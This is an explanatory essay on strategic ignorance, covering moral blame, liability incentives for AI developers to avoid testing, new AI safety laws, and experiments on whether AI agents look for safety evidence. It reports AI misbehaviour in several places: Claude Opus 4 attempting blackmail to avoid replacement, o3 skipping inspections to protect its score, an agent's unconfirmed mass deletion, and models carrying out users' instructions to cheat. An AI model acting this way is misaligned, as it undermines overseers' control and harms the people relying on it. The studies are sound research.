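It seems that people can be blameworthy for strategic ignorance, since they can know that avoiding the information is wrong. A landlord who thinks "I really ought to have this boiler checked" and refuses the inspection knows this. But others who avoid information may not see it so clearly. A landlord may decide that the gas company would have warned him of any real danger. Some of the dictators in the experiments may have thought that fairness only required them to act on what they already knew, and so saw nothing wrong in not pressing the button. Rosen and Zimmerman could blame these people only if they had come to think this way through some earlier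 wrong that they knew was wrong, and often they would not have.

The main alternative is to deny that blame needs such a starting point. Philosophers such as Nomy Arpaly hold that people are blameworthy when their acts show too little concern for what matters morally. On that view, the slaveholder in Wieland's example can be to blame even if she never noticed that she was avoiding a question and never acted against her conscience. This view fits more of our ordinary judgements, but some people will think it unfair to blame her for missing something nobody around her had pointed out.

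In *Ignorance of Wrongdoing and Mens Rea*, Husak (2022) considers what the sceptical side would mean for criminal law, exploring the idea that defendants who don't realise their conduct is wrong lack the mental state an offence requires. He expects most theorists to resist this idea and admits that some of its consequences should make its supporters hesitate.

Thomas Aquinas went further than the equal culpability thesis. In the *Summa Theologiae*, he argued that ignorance usually makes a sin less serious because it makes the act less voluntary. But he thought that choosing ignorance in order to sin more freely makes the act more voluntary and the sin worse, because the person wants to sin so much that he is willing to put up with ignorance to do it. He did not say the same of someone who is ignorant because he was too lazy to study, since that person never wanted to be ignorant.

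This fits the schemer, who commits the same wrong as someone who knows and also takes steps to protect himself. Husak and Callender likewise allow that some willfully ignorant people may be more culpable than people who know. But the comparison can change if the person who knows also takes precautions. A courier who opens the suitcase, sees the heroin and prepares a false story for customs has planned just as carefully as one who refuses to open it so that his story will be true.

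### Good reasons not to know

Hellman (2009), in *Willfully Blind for Good Reason*, describes two professionals who deliberately avoid knowing something and seem right to do so. A criminal defence lawyer suspects that a client plans to lie in court but doesn't try to confirm it. A doctor who treats pain suspects that a patient may be lying about their pain but doesn't investigate.

Lawyers and doctors have good reason not to investigate everyone they serve. A lawyer generally may not present testimony that he knows is false, so a lawyer who investigated his own clients might have to keep them from testifying because he had concluded they were lying. Clients would also learn to tell him less. A doctor who treated every patient with suspicion would leave some people in real pain without relief.

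Hellman argues that neither Husak and Callender's account nor one based on recklessness can distinguish these professionals from drug couriers. The lawyer may well avoid the truth to escape the consequences of knowing it, which is the motive Husak and Callender require. He also knowingly takes a risk. Hellman proposes that contrived ignorance is culpable when the decision to stay ignorant is itself unjustified, which is true of the courier's decision but not the lawyer's.

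That rule is a good guide to whether someone deserves any blame for his ignorance, but a poor guide to whether he is as blameworthy as someone who knows. Simons reports another of Sarch's examples, in which a drug manufacturer decides not to study a possible danger to a few patients because the delay would deprive many others of an effective medicine. Even if that decision is wrong, it may be only narrowly so, and the manufacturer is less culpable than one who sells the drug knowing that it will severely harm some patients.

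Blind review is a less controversial case. Many academic journals hide authors' names from reviewers. Reviewers could often find the name with a quick search, but they should not, because knowing it might influence a judgement that ought to depend on the work. They still have no excuse for ignoring signs that the data are fake, because it is part of their duty to judge whether the data are real.

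### When people must find out

A duty to inquire depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how much it costs to check. Suppose an inspection of the landlord's boiler costs $200, a new boiler costs $2,000, and we count the poisoning of a tenant as a $1 million loss. If p is the chance that the boiler leaks, the landlord's choices have these average costs:

- leaving the boiler alone: 1,000,000p
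- inspecting it and replacing it only if it leaks: 200 + 2,000p
- replacing it without an inspection: 2,000

Inspecting the boiler is better than leaving it alone once p is above about 1 in 5,000. If the worst result were a $10,000 loss, p would have to be above 1 in 40. Both figures are far below the "high probability" that American courts require for willful blindness. Someone can therefore have a duty to check even when the probability is far too low for a court to treat his failure to check as knowledge.

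If p is above 90%, the inspection is a waste of money and he should replace the boiler. He can also skip the inspection if he doesn't let the flat. A duty to inquire is therefore usually a duty not to take a risk without checking first, and someone who gives up the risky plan doesn't need to check.

These calculations cover one inquiry at a time, so following them can be too demanding for someone like Lynch's toothbrush shopper, who would have to check every item in the basket.

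Roles can strengthen or weaken the duty to inquire. The landlord owes his tenant more than a visitor who notices the same smell of gas does, because he takes the rent, controls the boiler and is the person the tenant relies on to keep it safe. The visitor may still have to say something, but he doesn't have to pay for an inspection. The defence lawyer has less of a duty to look into his suspicions than he otherwise might, partly because police and prosecutors have the job of testing his client's story. That reason is weaker when nobody else can investigate.

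## Do AI developers have reason to avoid testing, and have they done so?

The companies that develop the most capable AI models are often the only ones that can investigate what could go wrong with them, because they employ most of the leading experts and control access to the systems. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the prospect of being sued can discourage these developers from investigating. Tort law lets injured people sue for compensation, and Ramakrishnan considers it the only existing American legal institution that governs AI development in any general way.

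If a company finds a danger in its product, a victim's lawyer can use the finding as evidence that the product can cause the injury and that the company knew of the danger. Proof that the company knew can lead to punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation as punishment. Bad findings can also hurt a company's reputation, even if nobody sues.

None of this is unique to AI. Ramakrishnan cites Wendy Wagner's 1997 article on chemical manufacturers, *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*. But regulators can order makers of chemicals and cars to run tests, recall products or disclose information, and AI developers have faced little such regulation. Ramakrishnan doesn't think developers act purely out of self-interest, but sees no reason to assume they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers of dangerous products.

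### When not testing is cheaper

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a firm's new model has a defect that would do 100 units of harm. A test that would certainly find the defect costs 1, and fixing the defect costs 70. If the firm releases a defective model without testing it, courts will make the firm pay 60 on average, because some victims will fail to prove their case. If the firm knows of the defect and releases the model anyway, it will pay 150.

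| What the firm does | Average cost to the firm | Average cost to everyone, including victims |
|---|---|---|
| Does not test | 0.2 × 60 = 12 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 |
| Tests and fixes any defect | 1 + 0.2 × 70 = 15 | 1 + 0.2 × 70 = 15 |
| Tests and ignores any defect | 1 + 0.2 × 150 = 31 | 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 21 |

The last column leaves out damages because they only move money from the firm to its victims. Testing and fixing is best overall, but the firm saves 3 by not testing.

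This firm is in the same position as the landlord who turns down a free boiler inspection. The test itself is cheap, but ignoring a defect costs the firm 60 before the test and 150 after it. Fixing the defect costs 70, so the firm would fix any defect it found, and it avoids the test for that reason.

If a court treated refusing to test as knowledge of the defect, not testing would cost the firm 0.2 × 150 = 30 on average, so it would test. A smaller change would also work, because testing is cheaper once the firm expects to pay more than 75 for an untested defect.

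Strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, is one way to give the firm a reason to test. If it always paid the full 100, not testing would cost it 20. Ramakrishnan doubts this would work in practice, because juries would still award more against a company that knew, and evidence that a model can cause harm would cost more to a firm that has to pay for every harm a victim can trace to it.

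Ramakrishnan describes a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, it can log how people use it. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy in a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to prove which model it was. Any liability rule that requires such proof therefore gives the developer some reason to publish the weights, even though this is riskier. Under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it failed to take reasonable care, a jury can at least hold that choice against the developer.

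### When records protect the firm

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that careful documentation reduces a developer's exposure to lawsuits, because a developer's records are the best way to prove in court that it took reasonable care. The paper also warns developers that matching their competitors' precautions may not protect them. In a 1932 American case, a court found a tugboat's owner careless for not having a working radio receiver on board, even though most tugboats lacked one. The court reasoned that a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost.

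Kierans and colleagues think courts could apply the same reasoning to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST. A companion document suggests that developers should have a plan for halting work on a system that poses unacceptable risks. Kierans and colleagues say many leading developers seem to have no such plan and may already be breaching their duty of care. That claim is rather strong, since a court may consider a voluntary guide but doesn't have to adopt it.

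Kierans and colleagues take their evidence that records reduce liability from other industries. In a study of nuclear power, Decker and Rauhut consulted judges, lawyers and insurers, who confirmed that good documentation of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. Kierans and colleagues also cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, which describes "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formally correct procedures. Insurers' views on reactors are only weak evidence of how juries will treat AI companies. The argument also works best for a company that acted on what it found, because a memo showing that managers read a warning and ignored it would help the other side's lawyers.

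The two arguments are compatible. Suppose the firm in the example also faces a 10% chance of causing some other harm that no test would reveal. It would pay 60 for that harm if it had no test records, but only 20 if it could show a jury how carefully it had tested. Testing would then cost 15 + 0.1 × 20 = 17, and not testing would cost 12 + 0.1 × 60 = 18, so the firm would test. Neither article measures which effect is larger in real lawsuits.

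Whether developers have reason to avoid testing may depend on how well known the danger is. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains that negligence law compares a developer with a reasonably prudent one, so a developer gains nothing by pleading ignorance of a commonly used technique. But the law doesn't expect developers to use research that is not yet established in practice. Negligence law therefore gives developers a reason to run the familiar tests, but much less reason to look for new dangers. Ramakrishnan worries most about dangers that are still poorly understood, such as AI systems that escape human control or help people make biological weapons.

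A victim who sues over a missing test must also show that the test would have prevented the injury. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, thinks this will often be impossible because nobody can trace what happens inside a model, so he favours strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have relaxed such requirements before. For example, when a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning.

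### Unlikely catastrophes

The firm in the example would not count as willfully blind, because the Supreme Court's test requires believing that the fact in question is highly probable, and the firm sees only a 20% chance. The worst outcomes people fear from AI are probably much less likely than 20% for any one model. A firm that sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that its model could help someone cause a mass killing can refuse to check without being willfully blind.

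Negligence law has no such threshold, because the care it requires depends on both the likelihood and the severity of harm. A 0.1% chance of $200 billion in damage is an expected loss of $200 million, which would justify a very expensive test. But a firm cannot pay more in damages than it has.

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible catastrophe that would do $200 billion in damage. The developer can choose a basic safety programme for $10 million, an advanced one for $50 million or a comprehensive one for $200 million. One can use these figures to work out what each step up is worth to the public and to a strictly liable developer that can lose only its $5 billion.

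| Step | Added cost | Fall in risk | Average harm avoided | Average saving to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to basic | $10 million | 2% to 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Basic to advanced | $40 million | 1% to 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Advanced to comprehensive | $150 million | 0.5% to 0.1% | $800 million | $20 million |

All three steps are worth taking for the public, but this developer would stop at the basic programme. A negligence rule gives it some reason to go further, because a jury that thinks the developer was careful enough may not make it pay damages. Ramakrishnan thinks even that incentive is inadequate when the possible harm is so large.

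Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, add that lawsuits can take years and most end in settlements, so courts are slow to establish what developers must do. In a September 2024 newspaper article, Ramakrishnan called regulation possibly premature and favoured building on tort law, but has since become more pessimistic about relying on courts. The 2026 article concludes that, because highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging, the law must require developers to investigate the risks they create and give independent people the power to check that they do.

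### Duties to test and report

Lawmakers in Europe and three American states have imposed some of these duties.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it does about testing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for the largest general-purpose models began in August 2025 | Requires developers to evaluate these models and try to make them misbehave |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise their results |
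| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Has similar duties, with faster reporting of incidents |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 | Adds a yearly independent audit |
| Illinois's SB 3444 | A bill that the state senate sent back to a committee in May 2026 | Would protect some developers from lawsuits if they publish safety documents |

The European law is the only one of these that directly requires developers to test. It applies to general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and presumes that a model does so if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must document the tests, and Kierans and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Office can demand to see developers' internal records.

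Victims have no such right under the Act. A proposed companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have let courts order developers of certain high-risk systems to hand over evidence. If a developer refused, the court could have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. This would have reduced the advantage of hiding records, but the European Commission dropped the proposal in 2025.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts California, New York and Illinois as the states with laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says the three laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement, and reports that OpenAI has endorsed this approach as the basis for a national standard.

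*California SB 53* (2025), the text of the Californian law in AGORA, requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The developer must follow that framework and, when it releases a model, summarise its assessments and their results. Because the developer chooses the tests, it can reduce the number it has to run by promising fewer. California can fine a developer for breaking its promises, which gives a cautious developer a reason to keep them vague.

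The fine is at most $1 million per violation. The law defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so each fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A firm could easily lose more by delaying a release.

SB 53 also leaves out many models and harms. It covers only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, which excludes capable models that took fewer. To count as catastrophic under the law, a risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A company could therefore obey the law without testing how its chatbot responds to suicidal teenagers.

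The reporting rules depend on what a developer knows. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it, so a company that would rather not report might put off deciding what happened. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) makes this harder by giving the developer 72 hours from when it determines that an incident occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one did. But a developer that doesn't monitor its models may never learn enough, and then neither state's deadline starts.

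New York raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations, but the law doesn't create a right for victims to sue. Governor Hochul had called the original bill not specific enough. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments she signed in March 2026 as bringing it into line with California's law.

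Illinois goes further. Large developers there will have to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits start in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. An auditor can catch a developer that skipped a test it had promised to run, but may have nothing to catch if the developer never promised the test.

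Auditors may not be very independent either. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the outside testing organisations and make up most of their staff, and that some probably still own shares in those companies. These organisations have also depended on the companies' goodwill for access to the models. A legal duty to hire an auditor reduces that dependence, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

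Congress could replace the state laws. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House proposal to override them for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that by September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would also override them, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. A federal duty of care would give developers more reason to test than the state fines do if courts read it as including a duty to test.

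### Rewards for looking

A legislature can also offer developers protection from liability in return for openness. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The text of the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*.

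This shield could make ignorance more attractive. A developer that has never looked for a danger, and has no particular reason to suspect it, is not reckless and would be safe from lawsuits. In the example, the firm's liability for an untested defect would fall from 60 to nothing, but it would still pay 150 for a defect it knew about. Testing would still cost 15, so not testing would be cheaper.

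The shield's effect would depend largely on what the published documents had to contain. If only firms that had run a specified set of tests could claim it, the shield would reward testing. In the version of the example with another harm that no test could reveal, a firm that tested would pay nothing for that harm. Its total cost would be 15 if it tested and still 18 if it did not.

American credit law offers a narrower protection. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender can test itself for discrimination and withhold the results from its opponents, as long as it corrects any likely violations it finds. A similar privilege for AI tests would help firms that fear how a jury might interpret their records. It would not help the firm in the original example, which avoids the test because a bad result would force it to spend 70 on a fix. The privilege would also deprive victims of evidence.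 California and New York laws exempt incident reports and summaries of some risk assessments from public-records requests, but neither law gives a developer's test results this kind of privilege in court.

Ramakrishnan suggests instead that a developer pay extra damages if it loses a lawsuit and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent investigators. An extra 20 would be enough in the example, since the firm would then expect to pay 80 for an untested defect and not testing would cost 16. For catastrophes that would bankrupt a company, Ramakrishnan suggests making directors personally liable if they had not hired independent investigators. These penalties would apply only after someone has been hurt and won in court, and Ramakrishnan doubts they would be enough without regulation.

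Whistleblower protections address a different problem, since employees may know things their company would prefer not to hear. SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees who work on catastrophic risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company, and must normally pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter. Directors who receive these reports will find it hard to claim later that they weren't told. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* lists whistleblower protections in SB 315 too, but New York's amended law has no section on them.

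An employee can report that the company skipped a test it had promised, but no one knows what the test would have found.

### The lawsuits over OpenAI's testing

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company never ran a test, ran it without keeping a record, or recorded the result and kept it secret. These failings differ because only in the first is the company ignorant of the danger. In the other two, the company, or at least some of its employees, knew about it.

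The best-known allegations about testing concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged him. According to Ramakrishnan's summary of the complaint, they also allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch forward to beat Google's Gemini by one day, that this "compressed months of planned safety evaluation into just one week", and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Several later suits make similar claims, and one also alleges that Microsoft approved the release knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short.

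OpenAI denies being careless. In its formal answer to the Raine complaint, it said it had done "thorough testing, including state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health", and cited its published safety scorecard as evidence that GPT-4o had passed. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can test a model well for the dangers it has listed but have too little time to look for others.

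A complaint is not evidence, and these plaintiffs have a strong incentive to describe OpenAI's conduct as shocking, because punitive damages depend on how badly a jury thinks the company behaved. Early rulings don't settle much either. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of a suit against Character Technologies, another chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks only whether they would justify a trial.

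The allegations about GPT-4o, even if all true, describe haste more clearly than strategic ignorance. A company that was merely in a hurry would be glad to have the results of the missing tests if they took no time to get, while a strategically ignorant company would still refuse them. Altman allegedly cut the tests short because of a competitor's launch date, not because he feared what they would find. The alleged decision to overrule the safety staff could still be negligent or reckless, and the motive would matter little to the victims.

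The suits also illustrate Ramakrishnan's argument about incentives. The plaintiffs rely on the objections of OpenAI's own safety researchers. A company that wanted to avoid such lawsuits could give its researchers more time, or it could make sure their objections never appear in writing.

### Meta's research on children

The accusations against Meta are closer to strategic ignorance, although they concern its virtual-reality headsets and social networks rather than its AI models. In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Savage said the company deliberately turned a blind eye to children under 13 who were using its headsets, because acknowledging them would require it to remove them and report fewer users to shareholders.

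The law makes this motive plausible. A US children's privacy law usually applies to general-audience services only if the company actually knows that a user is under 13. A company may therefore avoid the law's duties by not finding out users' ages.

Sattizahn said that during an interview in Germany, a family told researchers that adults had sexually propositioned a young child in virtual reality. He said Meta then had the researchers delete the evidence. If this is true, Meta had already learned of the danger and got rid of the record.

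Meta said the whistleblowers had combined a few examples into a false story, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on subjects such as young people's safety since the start of 2022. It also said that privacy rules require companies to delete information about children under 13 that was collected without a parent's consent. That could explain why Meta deleted a recording of a child's experiences, but not why it could not keep an anonymous note of the danger. The number of studies is also weak evidence that Meta allowed the ones most likely to embarrass it.

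In October 2025, a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that Meta could not use lawyer-client confidentiality to withhold certain messages in which its lawyers had advised researchers to limit or remove findings about harm to teenagers. Meta called the messages routine legal advice and said nobody had deleted any findings. The judge was deciding which documents the city's attorney general could see, not whether Meta had broken the law. The ruling is still better evidence than an accusation, because the judge had documents to consider, and it fits the claim that companies manage research with lawsuits in mind.

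### What AI companies have published about their own models

Developers have repeatedly published findings that make them look bad, which suggests that fear of lawsuits does not control what they investigate. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that, in a test, its model Claude Opus 4 read fictional emails saying that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values. In April 2026, as Ramakrishnan notes, Anthropic said a newer model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

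These findings carry less legal risk than they might seem to. Nobody was hurt in the blackmail test, so nobody could sue over it. A report that a model is dangerously good at finding security flaws is also an advertisement for its abilities. Such publications show that developers look for some alarming things, but they are weak evidence about whether developers look for findings that would help a particular victim win a lawsuit.

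In October 2025, two months after the Raine suit, OpenAI published an estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A plaintiff could use the figure to argue that OpenAI knew how many vulnerable people relied on its product. OpenAI released it in an announcement about how much safer its newer model had become, so it may have expected the figure to help its reputation overall. Still, a company that only wanted to avoid creating evidence would not have counted these users or published the result.

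So AI developers do not generally refuse to test their systems. None of the allegations against OpenAI shows that it turned down a test for fear of being liable for the result, and the accusations that come closest are about Meta's other products. But published findings can't show which tests a company decided not to run, and outsiders rarely find out unless an employee or a lawsuit reveals it.

Companies occasionally admit to gaps in their testing. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. It later explained that none of the tests it used to approve releases checked for this behaviour. Some of its expert testers had said that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because its other tests and a trial with users had gone well. OpenAI's account gives no sign that it feared what a test would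 show, but the testers' doubts had given it a reason to investigate before millions of people used the model.

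## Do AI agents avoid looking, and do people use them to avoid knowing?

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks such as making payments or deleting files. Like the company that built it, an agent can often check whether something is safe before acting. Safety researchers usually tell a model about a danger and watch what it does, so they don't learn whether it would have looked for the danger itself. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) let four models choose whether to look.

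### Inspect or skip

Each model played a professional about to launch an AI system, such as a clinical director with a new tool for sorting emergency patients. A successful launch earned 100 points, a launch that later failed lost 150, and a delayed or cancelled launch earned nothing. The model could inspect the safety evidence first or launch without looking at it. If it inspected the evidence, it then chose to halt, go ahead, or go ahead with a partial fix.

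Tafveez made 900 scenarios by combining five fields of work with:

- three probabilities that an inspection would find a problem (10%, 40% or 70%)
- four levels of severity, from a mislabelled setting to a bias against a protected group
- five costs of inspecting (0, 10, 30 or 60 points, or a mandatory review that might cancel the project)
- three kinds of evidence (a report on request, a report that might be somewhere in the records, or a mass of background material).

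Each model faced every scenario five times. When it could simply request a report, the results were:

| Model | Inspected overall | Inspected when likely problems were negligible | Inspected when they were severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 85% | nearly always |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 51% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% | nearly always |
| o3 | 48% | 15% | 89% |

Skipping was not always a mistake. If an undetected problem always makes the launch fail, and p is the chance of a problem, a model that launches without looking scores 100(1 − p) − 150p points on average. A model that looks, and halts if it finds a problem, averages 100(1 − p) minus the points deducted for looking. Before that deduction, looking adds 150p points, which is 15 when p is 10% and 105 when p is 70%. If the problem is harmless, looking adds nothing.

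A model that only maximized points should therefore have responded to both severity and probability, but these models responded much more to severity. Raising the probability from 10% to 70% increased the inspection rate by only 13 percentage points for o3, 14 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for Sonnet. The instructions did not say how likely an undetected problem was to ruin the launch, so the models had to infer that from its severity, but this doesn't explain why probability had so little effect.

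Models that looked and found a serious problem usually stopped. Both Claude models stopped in every case that called for it, while GPT-5.5 stopped in 94% of such cases and o3 in 88%.

### Is it the cost or the duty?

A model might skip an inspection because the inspection is expensive or because it would have to act on a bad result. Tafveez separated these reasons in 50 of the scenarios by changing only the inspection's price and what the model had to do if it found a problem.

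| Looking is... | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, with no duty to fix problems | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Free, with a duty that may delay or cancel the launch | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |
| 60 points, with no duty | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |
| 60 points, with a duty that may delay or cancel the launch | 55% | little change | 96% | little change |

All four models always looked when looking was free and created no duty. In the hidden-information game, about 40% of people don't look even though looking is free. This comparison overstates the difference between the models and people, because the models had to answer an explicit question about whether to look, and people also look more often when they have to answer one.

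Every model looked less often when looking lost it points. With a duty added, GPT-5.5 and Opus still looked every time when looking was free, and they looked more often than without the duty when looking lost them 60 points. If the models had mainly wanted to avoid a duty, adding one should have made them look less. Tafveez suggests that mentioning a duty may make an inspection seem like part of the procedure. By contrast, a duty makes the landlord who refuses a boiler inspection less willing to look.

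The exception is o3, which looked only 40% of the time when a finding might delay or cancel the launch. When Tafveez kept the duty but removed the mention of delay or cancellation, o3 looked 86% of the time. Tafveez concludes that the threat to the payoff deterred o3 more than the duty did, and that this weakens the case for strategic ignorance.

For o3, that distinction matters less than it seems. The landlord also objects to what his duty would cost him, not to duties in general. Suppose an inspection has a 40% chance of finding a minor problem that would not make the launch fail, and any finding cancels the launch. The expected score is then 100 points for skipping the inspection and 60 for doing it. A model that skips it for that reason is doing much the same as the landlord.

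Tafveez also removed the duty in cases where models had skipped the evidence under it. Without the duty, o3 looked in 16 of 25 cases, Sonnet in 2 of 25 and GPT-5.5 in none of 23. Tafveez had no eligible cases for Opus, which almost always looked when it had a duty. So o3 sometimes behaves as a strategically ignorant person would, and the other models rarely do.

Protecting its payoff doesn't fully explain even o3's behavior. In the main experiment, all the models tended to inspect more when requesting the report would trigger a review that might cancel the project than when it would lose them many points. A model that was only protecting its payoff should have been wary of that review too.

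The models' explanations don't establish why they skipped information, since a model could have a reason it never gives. A separate model classified nearly all the explanations for skipping as weighing costs against benefits, and none as strategic ignorance. But when Tafveez replaced the background material with a report that might exist, between 48% and 80% of selected decisions to skip changed, and many of the new explanations didn't mention the replacement. By contrast, Sonnet cited an increase in probability in more than 90% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases.

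Tafveez chose some of the 50 scenarios because models had often skipped the evidence in them, so the percentages in the second table don't show how often models avoid looking in general. The points were also imaginary, and the instructions listed exactly what each model could check, whereas an agent doing real work has to notice for itself that it is missing something.

### When nobody points out what to check

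Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EpiSEM-Bench*, came closer to that situation with ten models, some of them newer. In one task, a user asks an agent to pay a registered request for $42,800. The person who approved it may approve payments of only $30,000, so the payment is forbidden. The researchers hid facts like that limit from the agent's ordinary tools, but also gave it an audit tool that would return everything missing. Four of the models show how widely the results varied:

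| Model | Asked for the missing facts | Acted before getting them | Broke the rule with every fact visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 83% | 1% | 3% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 48% | 7% | 5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 2% | 75% | 76% |

In about half of cases, Claude-Haiku-5.5 didn't ask for the missing facts, but it rarely went ahead without them. GLM-4.7-Flash almost never asked and usually went ahead. However, it broke the rules about as often when it could see every fact, so it can't have been using ignorance as an excuse.

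Using the audit tool took only an extra step, and its results created no new duty, so this experiment can't show whether a model avoids facts because of what they would oblige it to do. Carelessness is a more likely explanation for most of these failures. In a clear example from *AgentAbstain* (2026), another set of tests, the model Gemini 3 Flash carried out a mass deletion without asking for confirmation and destroyed a directory it had just created, even though it had nothing to gain from not checking.

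### Letting the machine work out how to cheat

People can also use an agent to distance themselves from its actions. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. They could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they had seen.

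Some of the 597 participants in the first experiment reported the rolls themselves. The others used a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6". Some chose a set of example reports for the program to learn from, some honest and some not. The rest set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest, compared with 75% of those who wrote rules, 50% of those who chose examples and 15% of those who used the dial.

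Someone who turns the dial towards profit can leave the lie to the program instead of spelling it out, as they would have to when writing a rule. The 15% honesty figure depends on a strict definition that counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating. But the pattern also held when the researchers compared the numbers that participants reported or had the program report. The drop in honesty from 95% to 75% shows that some people cheated more through a machine even when they had to spell out how.

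Participants could not ask to see what the program would do, so nobody in this experiment refused to look. Their vague instructions gave them wiggle room, but they do not seem to have sought it out. In a second experiment, with 801 people, participants offered one of the three methods could report the rolls themselves instead. The researchers expected more of them to delegate when they could give vague instructions, but about half delegated with each method.

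Most people also instruct AI models in ordinary language rather than with a dial. When Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions this way, about a quarter asked for some cheating, close to the share who wrote dishonest rules. They asked machines to cheat no more than they asked other people to. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, people asked machines to cheat slightly more, intending them to declare 83% of the income on average, compared with 85% for people.

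The AI models complied far more often than people did. Human agents carried out between 25% and 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though they earned money for complying. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. Those models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The comparison still shows that a dishonest person who delegates to a human risks being refused.

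People can also delegate to an agent whose habits they like. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people tended to choose human agents who gave away the least. When Köbis and colleagues let participants choose agents by their past reports, participants preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

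Delegation doesn't always make people more selfish. One study of the collective risk dilemma, a game in which a group must contribute enough money to avoid a likely loss for everyone, found that delegating to artificial agents encouraged cooperation. Because selfish players also benefit when the group succeeds, they have a reason to cooperate, but they have no similar reason to report a die roll honestly.

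### Declining to learn why the AI decided

In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers who approved or rejected real $10,000 loans, with an AI system predicting which borrowers would fail to repay. They could choose whether to see its prediction and, separately, whether to see an explanation of it. Some explanations revealed that the system marked down borrowers for being women or not being white, and participants who saw this were more likely to overrule the system.

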